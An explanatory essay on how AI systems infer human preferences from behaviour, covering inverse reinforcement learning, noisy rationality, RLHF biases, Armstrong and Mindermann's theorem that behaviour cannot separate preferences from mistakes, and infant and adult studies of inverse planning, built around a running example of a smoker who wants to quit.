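# What human cognition can teach AI systems about learning human preferences and biases

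## What it takes to learn someone's preferences from what they do

Preference learning is the attempt to work out people's preferences from their behavior, so that an AI system can help them get what they want. A system that watched a daily smoker who wishes to quit could, after a month, learn to predict every cigarette, but it would be wrong if it concluded that the person wants to go on smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to show that a model can predict well and yet fail to identify what someone values.

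The smoker is the *actor*, the person whose behaviour is observed. The *observer* is whoever draws conclusions from that behaviour, here an AI system. The smoker's *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that puts a life without cigarettes above a life with them, and it remains the smoker's preference however badly the smoker pursues it. A *reward function* expresses the preference in numbers, say 1 for a day without smoking and 0 for a day with it. The *policy* is the full rule for how the smoker acts in every situation, such as over coffee, after a quarrel or at a party where everyone else is smoking. Watching for a month would show the observer a sample of the policy, and watching forever would show all of it but nothing more. The *planner* is the process that turns what the smoker wants (the reward function) into what the smoker does (the policy), errors included. A *bias* is a systematic,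 predictable departure from the choices that would best serve the actor's preferences. The smoker's bias is probably a pull towards immediate pleasure.

For some purposes the policy is enough. *Imitation learning* aims only to reproduce what an expert does, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that wrong guesses about the expert's preferences do no harm there as long as the copy improves. A tobacconist deciding how much to stock also needs to know only the smoker's policy. But if the smoker asks an assistant for help, the policy is not enough, because the assistant has to know which of the smoker's actions to support.

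Preferences also carry over to situations nobody has yet observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied so little that past sales could not show how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under a lower one.

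### Noisy rationality

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns by trial and error a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead tries to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a large-scale application that learned how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

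To get from behaviour to reward, the observer needs some assumption about the planner. Perfect planning would be the simplest, but then a single slip would refute every sensible hypothesis about what the actor wants. The usual choice is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely and errors are otherwise random:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of the action})$$

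The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the expression for each option by its sum over all the options gives the probabilities. The number β sets how reliably the actor picks the better option. At β = 0, the actor is equally likely to choose any option. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. For values in between, the actor picks the better option more often when the difference in value is larger. If abstaining is worth one point more than smoking, an actor with β = 1 abstains on 73 per cent of days, and an actor with β = 5 on more than 99 per cent.

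There are decent reasons for this formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it as the description that assumes the least about an actor who, on average, comes within some fixed distance of the best available reward. Economists arrived at the same formula independently. In their interpretation, as Rawat and Rust explain, the actor may be choosing perfectly, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the actor sees. The same spread of behaviour can therefore reflect either mistakes or good reasons hidden from the observer, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

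The Boltzmann formula also has a known weakness. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives it from axioms, one of which is that the relative odds of two options stay the same when a third is added. Suppose someone is indifferent between smoking and abstaining, so the formula gives each a probability of one half. If the shop then stocks a second, identical brand of cigarettes, the formula gives each of the three options one third. The probability of smoking rises to two thirds, even though the new brand gives the person no added reason to smoke. When options are this similar, the axiom fails, so the argument for the formula fails too.

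### An error that repeats every day

The more serious problem for preference learning is that noisy rationality treats each error as random and independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, and the observer already knows that the walker wants a short walk. The walker takes route A four days in a row. The model still predicts route B for the fifth day, with high confidence, because it assumes that once the current situation is known, past actions don't help predict the next one. But real people repeat themselves, out of habit or muscle memory or because they never checked the map.

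Laidlaw and Dragan correct the forecast by applying the exponential weighting to whole policies instead of single journeys. Under this model, someone who took route A on Monday probably has a policy of taking route A. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together, the method predicted real players far better than the standard model did. But it starts from a known reward function, so it improves predictions of what people will do given what they want.

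In the smoker's case, the observer is trying to find out what the person wants, and the noise assumption causes a different kind of problem. Understanding it requires knowing how the observer infers preferences, which is usually by Bayesian inference. The observer starts with a *prior*, its initial beliefs about which reward functions are likely, and a *generative model*, which produces behaviour from hidden causes by running a reward function through a planner to get a series of actions. For each candidate reward function, the observer uses the model to work out how probable the observed behaviour would be. It then raises its credence in the candidates that make the behaviour probable and lowers its credence in the others.

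An observer might consider only two hypotheses, one in which the actor values smoking a point above abstaining and one in which the actor values abstaining a point above smoking. With β at 1, a day with a cigarette has a probability of 73 per cent under the first hypothesis and 27 per cent under the second, so each such day multiplies the odds in favour of "wants to smoke" by about 2.7. If the odds start even, ten such days raise them to roughly 22,000 to one. Lowering β slows this down but cannot reverse it, because no amount of noise makes the worse option more likely than a coin toss. Even if the actor chose by coin toss, thirty smoking days in a row would have a probability of about one in a billion. The observer reaches the wrong answer and becomes more confident in it as data accumulate.

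The obvious remedy is to add a third candidate, an actor who wants to quit but whose planner gives too much weight to the next five minutes. Evans and colleagues do this, inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together. Smoking then counts less heavily against a wish to quit. But if this candidate also smokes on 73 per cent of days, the daily record doesn't change the prior odds between it and the contented smoker. Other observations sometimes help, but a theorem discussed in the next section shows that behaviour alone cannot, in general, distinguish preferences from biases. Evans gave Davey (2018) a more everyday example in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. You promised to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party at the last minute and you go. That could be a bias, or you could value living for the moment.

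Noisy rationality is still a useful model. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that estimating β from real human data, instead of using a default value, improves reward learning even when people err systematically, and that overestimating their rationality can do severe harm. The smoker example shows why. At β = 0.1, the same ten days move the odds only to 2.7 to one, so the observer is still mistaken but can more easily be corrected by further evidence. However, a single number cannot express the direction of an error or how it changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning a task and whose choices improve from poor to good. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring such a person's preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee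 is possible.

### The same assumption in the training of AI assistants

Chatbots learn what people prefer mostly from comparisons, and it may look as though this avoids the problem, since nobody has to interpret a habit. The usual technique is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions and collect judgments on which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They use these to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score, and then tune the language model to produce answers that score highly. The standard link between judgments and scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

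$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

where r is the score. This is noisy rationality with two options. Jeon and colleagues make the connection explicit: a comparison is a choice between two things on display, and a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done. They treat even switching off a robot as a choice, against the alternative of letting it carry on.

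RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also use comparisons made by AI systems. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not specify whose preferences they are.

When people judge answers, their systematic errors enter the data along with their preferences. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold the rationality parameter β constant across all judges and comparisons, which treats every departure from the true preference as uniform noise. Their example is the Linda problem, which describes a former philosophy student with a history of activism. Most people think she is more likely to be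 a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If most judges make the same mistake, the reward model learns to score it highly. Lambert lists more ordinary biases, such as favouring long or flattering answers and giving too much weight to the opening words.

Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for each comparison that a language model flags as probably biased, so that the comparison counts for less. They tested this on questions from two collections built to elicit biases, with simulated judges who picked the biased answer three times out of four. They report that the resulting models preferred unbiased answers more often than models without the correction. This is encouraging, but the questions came with an answer key (or, in the larger collection, a bias score that served as one), and there is no such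 key for whether the smoker should count as someone who enjoys smoking. The flagging model also needed twenty labelled examples of each bias, partly because its verdicts on some biases were reversed.

### Why human cognition is a place to look

People handle cases like this all the time. A friend who sees the smoker swear while lighting up, or hears about the third packet thrown in the bin, doubts that the smoker is happy smoking. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*, and Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that it develops within the first year of life. One leading account is that people do this by inverse planning, which means working out which desires and beliefs would have led a planner to the action they saw. They reach conclusions quickly and from very little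 evidence, though those conclusions may be wrong.

There are other reasons to study human cognition. Human brains assign value to things, so how they work bears on what there is to infer. Cultures pass values from one generation to the next, so children acquire them without anyone writing down a reward function. Cognitive scientists have turned much of this into formal models, often using the same mathematics of probability and reinforcement learning that AI researchers use. However, Ho and Griffiths recall engineers asking them for the current best model of human behaviour, ready to use, and having to tell them that no such model exists.

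Two kinds of model relate people's actions to their beliefs and desires. *Forward models* describe how people choose actions based on their beliefs and desires. One example is expected utility theory, which says that people pick whatever has the highest expected value. It applies to any situation but is false in many. The biases that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s describe particular situations more accurately, but give little guidance on which bias will dominate in a new one. *Inverse models* describe how people infer someone's beliefs and desires from that person's actions.

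A forward model can serve as the planner in IRL, in place of the usual assumption of noisy rationality, and researchers can test it against what people do. An inverse model describes how an onlooker reasons, including any assumptions about which actions count as mistakes. Researchers test it against what onlookers conclude, so it can pass even when the onlookers are wrong about the smoker.

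## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a mistake

A contented smoker and a smoker who wants to quit but keeps giving in can smoke on exactly the same days, and then a daily record can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a longer or more varied record wouldn't either, even for an observer who knew what the smoker would do in every possible situation.

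They describe a person as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Everything clever, hasty or weak-willed about the person belongs to p. A pair is *compatible* with the person's policy π if the planner turns that reward function into that policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer in this set-up already knows all of π and how the world responds to each action, so watching the person longer would add nothing. The only remaining task is to split π into p and R. The paper considers people who always do the same thing in the same situation, but this is a convenience, since a "situation" can include the person's whole history.

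For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. So complete knowledge of someone's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. Nobody's mind works like that planner, but ruling it out requires knowledge about minds that isn't in π.

The theorem still applies if we ask the smoker, because saying "I want to quit" is an action and so is already part of π. An observer who believes the statement assumes that the smoker's planner produces sincere and well-informed sentences. That may well be a good assumption, but π would be the same if the smoker said so only to please a doctor.

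For a Bayesian observer, every compatible pair of planner and reward function gives the observed behaviour a probability of 1, so the evidence does not change the relative odds of those pairs. The observer's conclusions about preferences therefore depend on its prior over planners, which must come from something other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a preference or an error that observation alone cannot establish. They regard their result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

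### Five explanations of one smoker

Suppose the smoker faces only two situations, having coffee and sitting at the desk. The smoker always smokes over coffee and never at the desk. All five pairs below produce exactly this policy.

| Planner | Reward over coffee | Reward at the desk | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and returns the observed policy | smoke 0, abstain 0 | smoke 0, abstain 0 | Nothing, because no outcome is better than any other |
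| Greedy: takes the higher immediate reward | smoke 1, abstain 0 | smoke 0, abstain 1 | Leaving everything as it is |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lower immediate reward | smoke −1, abstain 0 | smoke 0, abstain −1 | Hiding the cigarettes over coffee and offering them at the desk |
| Weak-willed: smokes over coffee regardless, takes the higher reward at the desk | smoke 0, abstain 1 | smoke 0, abstain 1 | Helping the smoker quit |
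| Weak-willed, negated: smokes over coffee regardless, takes the lower reward at the desk | smoke 0, abstain −1 | smoke 0, abstain −1 | Helping the smoker to smoke at the desk too |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. The indifferent pair puts all the information about the smoker in the planner and none in the reward function. The greedy pair puts it all in the reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for whatever the smoker does. Negating both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair produces the anti-greedy pair, and doing the same to the weak-willed pair produces the last row of the table. The planner −p is the one that treats R as p treats −R. The minus signs therefore cancel, so (−p, −R) always produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and every explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart in which the person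 wants the opposite.

Most people would immediately choose the row with the weak-willed smoker, but nothing in the smoker's behaviour favours it. A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two similar examples. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may not really want it and drink it only because they can't wake up otherwise. Someone who has never touched heroin may really want it, because after trying it they would be happy and keep taking it, so their abstinence may be a mistake. Both explanations combine a hidden preference with an error that conceals it. The first is reasonable and the second is monstrous, but an AI system that knew only what people do would have no grounds for treating them differently.

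### The three-button agent

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a smaller example, in which the observer knows the agent's entire algorithm as well as its policy. An agent, H, has two buttons, B0 and B1. It starts by pressing B0 repeatedly. Each time an outsider presses a third button, X, H switches to its other button. After many turns, H shuts off.

Three reward functions fit this agent. H might want B0 pressed, in which case X makes it act against its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It might want B1 pressed, in which case X frees it to do so, as a release from tiresome social obligations would. Or it might be fully rational, and X changes which button gives it pleasure. The algorithm is the same in all three cases.

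One reader objected that H is simpler than a thermostat and so has no bearing on people. Another asked what preferences a retractable pen has. Armstrong answered that H is an example, not a proof, and that many of the values people haven't examined closely do behave like H, swayed by influences that may or may not be relevant to them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the everyday case of manipulative adverts, after which people buy the product and a naive system concludes that they like it. As with X's effect on H, the question is whether the advert changed their tastes or overrode them.

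### What a wrong split can cost

An assistant that doesn't know which reward function is right might still hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. The measure of how badly it does is *regret*, the gap between the best result available and the result it gets. If the assistant follows policy a and the person's reward function is R, the regret is

$$\text{Reg}(a, R) = V^*_R - V^a_R$$

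where the second term is the total reward that a can expect, measured by R, and the first is the most that any policy could expect. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals, which gives, for every policy a,

$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(a, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{a',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(a', R)$$

In words, whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

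The negated twin of R shows why. Suppose the best policy earns 10 points under R and the worst earns −10. A cautious assistant follows a policy that earns 4, so its regret is 6. If the person wants the exact opposite, every score changes sign. The same policy then earns −4 while the best policy earns 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20, the difference between the best and worst scores, as they would for any other policy. So at least one of them is always 10 or more.

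Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret near-maximal in their introduction, but the bound they cite is weaker. This regret is also a worst case over all reward functions, including ones no human has ever had. An assistant with sensible views about what people want would usually do much better, but only because those views are normative assumptions.

### Why more environments don't help

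Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine rewards, even when the actor is perfectly rational. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, changes neither the ranking of outcomes nor the best policy. Other ambiguity matters but can be resolved. If the only way to the smoking area leads past the coffee machine, an observer can't tell which of the two an employee is heading for until somebody moves the coffee machine. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, whose classification Armstrong and Mindermann use, resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching an optimal actor in a class of environments that covers every way the world could respond to actions.

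That remedy depends on knowing that the actor is optimal. When the planner is unknown, behaviour in a new environment becomes another part of π, and a planner that returns π returns the new part too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason it is generally impossible to identify rewards robustly from demonstrations.

A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposed inferring preferences from how choices change over time. A small child choosing between a cupcake and a cricket may at first put the cricket in their mouth and cry, but by the fiftieth occasion the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If people learn from experience, their later choices should reveal their preferences better than their earlier ones. This assumption is reasonable for planners and probably holds for snacks, but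 it fails for the smoker, whose first cigarette may well have tasted foul and who now has one every morning.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

The main result of Armstrong's later paper with Mindermann is that favouring simple explanations doesn't help separate preferences from mistakes. Any finite set of measurements fits infinitely many laws of nature, and scientists choose the simplest law that fits. This preference, called Occam's razor, gets around similar impossibility results in many learning problems, and Armstrong wrote that he had initially thought simplicity might help here too. "Wants to quit but gives in over coffee" seems a neater explanation of the smoker's behaviour than a planner that lists what the smoker does in every situation.

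They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Take any compatible pair (p, R). One further instruction, "apply p to R", produces the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. In the other direction, a few extra lines turn a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair the lines are "return π" and "every reward is zero". For the greedy pair they are "give 1 to whatever π would do" and "pick the action with the highest reward". The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs on top. So for every compatible pair,

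$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c$$

where p with the subscript π is the indifferent planner, 0 is the empty reward function, and c is the small cost of the extra lines. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs satisfy the same inequality. However long and intricate a full description of human behaviour is, c doesn't grow with it. The negated twin is also cheap:

$$K(-p, -R) \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c$$

"Gives in over coffee" seemed like a shorter explanation only because it was incomplete. A compatible pair has to reproduce everything a real smoker does.

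Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising running time as well as length would barely affect the indifferent pair, because its planner takes hardly longer to run than π itself. The greedy pair looks slow because it has to call π once for every available action, but they sketch a way to speed up both it and the anti-greedy pair, provided the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

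The proof of these inequalities assumes a "reasonable" programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the smoker is the single symbol 0 and every alternative takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require that a handful of basic operations, such as negating twice or searching for the highest reward, add at most c to the length of a program, where c is "intuitively low enough". Ordinary programming languages would surely meet this requirement, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

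The remaining claim is that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and failings, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture and argue for it informally. A sensible pair has to describe errors in great detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to get such differences right. People's judgments about what is rational also vary between and within cultures, and a person sometimes changes their mind after hearing an argument. So a sensible pair seems to include facts about whoever is doing the judging, which aren't in π. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for splitting behaviour into wants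 and errors, without finding one.

### Does this defeat Occam's razor?

A good objection to the conjecture is that everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with the sensible pair being the simplest of all. The degenerate pairs each contain a program for π. If the shortest such program runs a sensible planner on a sensible reward function, then each degenerate pair contains the sensible pair plus a few lines of extra code, and a search for the shortest explanation would reach the sensible pair first. The complexity of human errors is not evidence against this, because human behaviour is complicated and any program for it will be long. Evidence against it would have to show that the sensible pair is longer than the *shortest* program for π.

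The paper's best answer is that a sensible pair has to carry enough information for both the policy and a very detailed map of the person's errors, showing how far their behaviour falls short of what they want in every situation. For the indifferent and greedy pairs the shortfall is zero everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is the same at every step. But more information doesn't always take a longer program. If the shortest program for π runs a planner on a reward function, including the map adds almost nothing to its length. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nobody has found an easy way to get from the policy to such a map, and they concede that this is only indicative.

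The objection succeeds, I think, against the claim that simplicity *must* fail.

It gives no reason to expect that simplicity will work, though. The brain need not have evolved as a simple planner attached to a simple reward function. If the shortest program that produces someone's behaviour has twenty interacting parts, somebody still has to decide which parts an AI system should serve and which it should correct for.

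The size of c also matters. A simplicity prior usually halves the credence for each extra bit, so a pair that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. (p, R) and (−p, −R) can therefore have different probabilities even though they are within c of each other. But the proof doesn't show which of the two is shorter, and the answer may depend on the programming language.

A related worry is that the argument would also defeat Occam's razor in physics, where the razor plainly works. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. One could equally posit an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, which would be the equivalent of the indifferent planner. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers with a theory called Angel General Relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around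 exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour either theory over the other, but this hardly matters because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, yet an AI system would act very differently depending on which one it followed. According to *preferences as an instinctive stance*, this is because the purpose of ascribing preferences to people is to satisfy them, not to predict what they will do.

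That reply is a little too simple, because physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened under different initial conditions, and a list of actual events is useless for that. But they can often test a law by setting up new conditions and watching what happens. The equivalent experiment on the smoker would keep the planner fixed, change the reward function and observe what the smoker did. An experimenter can offer the smoker money to abstain, but that changes the smoker's circumstances rather than the reward function, and the experimenter can learn about the planner from the result only by assuming how much the smoker wants the money.

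### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns policies, but a brain also has internal processes that produce its behaviour. Two people could behave identically for different reasons, and those processes might reveal the reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Only a pair of tens, which would give Bob four of a kind, could beat her. Bob is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been betting very confidently by the time Alice calls.

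She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Her algorithm would distinguish them. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants Bob, she estimates it from his manner and calls if it is *below* a half.

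This works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what their labels suggest. A program might have a variable named "probability of winning", but neurons aren't labelled. Armstrong made the same point in a talk, using an agent whose design is completely known. Its observations feed into knowledge, knowledge influences preferences, and the two together select an action. If someone erases the labels, we can swap "knowledge" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. We can also redraw the boundaries so that nearly the whole mechanism counts as knowledge and only a small part as preferences.

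Daniel Filan, who was in the audience, suggested that people mean more by "preference" than just anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was necessary. One could require, for instance, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which would rule out many ways of labelling the diagram. Brain data can then help identify preferences, although neuroscientists find several systems that assign value, not one. But no brain scan could establish the requirement itself, because it is a claim about what preferences are.

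In practice, people constantly make such claims without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article that is obviously not clickbait. The programmer treats this as a bug and patches it, but the judgment that the article is "obviously" not clickbait depends on the programmer's own values. The patch tends to work because other people have similar values. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise note that people's judgments of one another often agree, and infer that people share normative assumptions.

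## How people infer desires from actions

*Inverse planning* is the leading account of how people reach similar conclusions about what someone wants from the same behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) introduces it with the example of a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. An onlooker thinks of such explanations at once, although they can see only her movements.

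According to the theory, the onlooker has a rough idea of how a sensible person plans, that is, of what someone with given beliefs and desires would probably do in a given place. The onlooker then reasons backwards from the action. Ignoring beliefs for the moment, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{desire} \mid \text{action, situation}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{desire, situation}) \times P(\text{desire} \mid \text{situation})$$

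The last factor is the onlooker's prior.

Baker and colleagues' inverse planning model assumes a noisily rational planner, so it uses the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but it describes what observers conclude, rightly or wrongly. Inverse planning is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The observer reaches an answer by assuming that the actor plans sensibly, and so never considers that the smoker might hate cigarettes and always choose what they hate.

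### Why a costly choice reveals more

Most actions take some effort, and onlookers seem to allow for it. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this everyday reasoning the *naive utility calculus*. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, break it down into three assumptions. Actors choose whatever has the highest utility. Utility is the reward of the outcome S minus the cost of the action A:

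$$U(A, S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

And the cost depends on both the actor and the situation, so the same wall costs a toddler more than an adult.

Suppose an actor walks past an apple, which would have taken 1 unit of effort to get, and fetches an orange that takes 3. The observer thinks it equally likely that the orange is worth 4 more to the actor than the apple or that the two fruits are worth the same. The actor is noisily rational with β = 1. If the orange is worth 4 more, its utility advantage after subtracting the 2 units of extra effort is 4 − 2 = 2, so the actor fetches it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If the fruits are worth the same, the orange is 2 worse and the probability is 0.12. After seeing the choice, the observer assigns a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88 to the actor preferring oranges.

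With both fruits equally close, the same choice would say much less:

| Cost of the orange | Chance of choosing it if it is worth 4 more | Chance of choosing it if the fruits are worth the same | Observer's credence afterwards that it is worth 4 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 less than the apple | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Same as the apple | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 2 more than the apple | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

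Someone who loves oranges and someone who doesn't care about them are both most likely to take one when it is close. Taking an orange that is farther away is stronger evidence of loving them, because the extra distance deters an indifferent person far more than an orange lover.

In this example the observer knows what the walk costs, and in life this is often a guess. Some people like walking. If the observer adds a third hypothesis, that the fruits are worth the same and distance costs this actor nothing, the choice has probability 0.50 under it. Starting from one third each, the credence that the actor prefers oranges ends at 0.59 instead of 0.88. In the general version that Liu and colleagues give, the observer therefore infers rewards and costs together:

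$$P(R, C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid C, R) \times P(R, C)$$

Someone who walks past a nearby apple to get an orange farther away may like oranges, or may just like walking. If the observer is right that the person plans sensibly, only someone who likes walking will still go to the farther fruit when both are apples.

### Infants

Liu and colleagues tested whether ten-month-olds reason like this. Infants can't report what they expect, so the researchers timed how long they looked at short films, on the standard assumption that infants look longer at what surprises them. In the first experiment, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but turned back at a medium one. For a second companion it jumped the medium barrier and turned back at a high one. Anyone who applies the naive utility calculus can put these four events in order:

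$$C(\text{low}) < R(\text{first}) < C(\text{medium}) < R(\text{second}) < C(\text{high})$$

So the character must value the second companion more. It approached and refused each companion once, and every jump took the same time, so this preference could not be inferred from the number of approaches or the duration of the jumps.

The barriers then disappeared, and the character stood between the two companions on level ground. The infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it went to the first companion and 21.8 seconds when it went to the second. A second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and the averages were 30.9 and 27.1 seconds. In both experiments, the character had moved higher to reach the companion it valued more, so the infants might have learned a rule about height. The third experiment used gaps in the ground instead. The infants first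 saw a ball roll off the edge and shatter, and the average looking times were about 23 and 17.5 seconds. Eighty infants took part across the three experiments.

The difference was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so this is a tendency in the group and not something every infant showed. Liu and colleagues also compared several computational models on their own results and those of earlier studies. Only a model with abstract variables for both cost and reward accounted for all of the findings, unlike models that used just one of these variables or relied on particular visible cues.

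Other experiments support parts of this account. *Better Together* reports that fourteen-month-olds looked longer when a character took a needlessly hard way to its goal (10.3 seconds) than when it took the easy way (8.1 seconds). However, Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that nine-month-olds expected a character to keep pursuing its earlier goal when new options appeared, even though the character had never chosen between that goal and the new options. So an infant who expects someone to keep pursuing a goal has not necessarily inferred what they like. That expectation alone can't explain the results with barriers, ramps and gaps, because the character had pursued both goals equally often.

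The origin of this ability is unclear. Ten-month-olds cannot yet jump over barriers, but they have lifted their arms against gravity and watched other people move about. Liu (2021) suggests that three-month-olds who have not learned to reach for things are unsure whether reaching is an intentional action. Liu and colleagues left open whether infants treat risk the same way they treat effort, and *Dangerous Ground* has since reported that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

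Researchers also find it hard to separate how hard a task is from how much someone wants to achieve it. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, the toddlers may have favoured agents who helped with the harder task simply because it was harder. Or they may have inferred that anyone who attempts a steep hill must badly want to reach the top, and favoured whoever helped satisfy the stronger desire.

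Liu and Spelke (2017) cite evidence that by the age of five, children explain people's actions by assuming that they planned them for the greatest utility. The most direct test of preference inference in childhood is *The child as econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014), which uses the logit model, the economists' version of noisy rationality. According to *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), the study compared the model with children's inferences from eleven different choices. That is a small number for telling theories apart, and adults can be tested on many more.

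### Dots in mazes

In the first experiment by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, sixteen people at MIT watched films of a dot moving across a grid that contained three possible goals and a wall. In the cover story, the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of the goals. Each of the 99 films stopped before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

In some films the wall was solid, and in others it had a gap. A dot that went around a solid wall could equally well be heading for goal A or goal B. When the wall had a gap that led more directly to B, the same movements made people think B was much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Participants judged the path against the routes the dot had not taken, as the fruit example would suggest.

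Baker and colleagues measured how closely four models correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. A model in which the dot has one fixed goal scored 0.82. Allowing the dot to stop somewhere on the way raised this to 0.93, and allowing it to change its goal raised it to 0.97. But the fourth model, a crude rule that ignored planning and took the dot's goal to be whatever it had last moved towards, scored 0.96.

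The rule does so well because most of the films were easy. Under any theory, a dot that heads straight for something probably wants it. The rule failed on a few films in which the dot had gone around a wall with a gap and its latest steps pointed equally towards A and B. People remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about equal ratings.

A second group of 16 people saw the dot's complete path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier moment. The model with changing goals scored 0.95, the crude rule 0.91 and the model with a fixed goal 0.57. In a third experiment, 23 people saw up to four journeys by the same dot and predicted its route from a new starting point. If the dot had repeatedly detoured through the same spot, people expected it to do so again. The model with stops on the way scored 0.96. The fixed-goal model scored −0.03, and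 both the model with changing goals and the crude rule, after some adaptation, scored 0.54.

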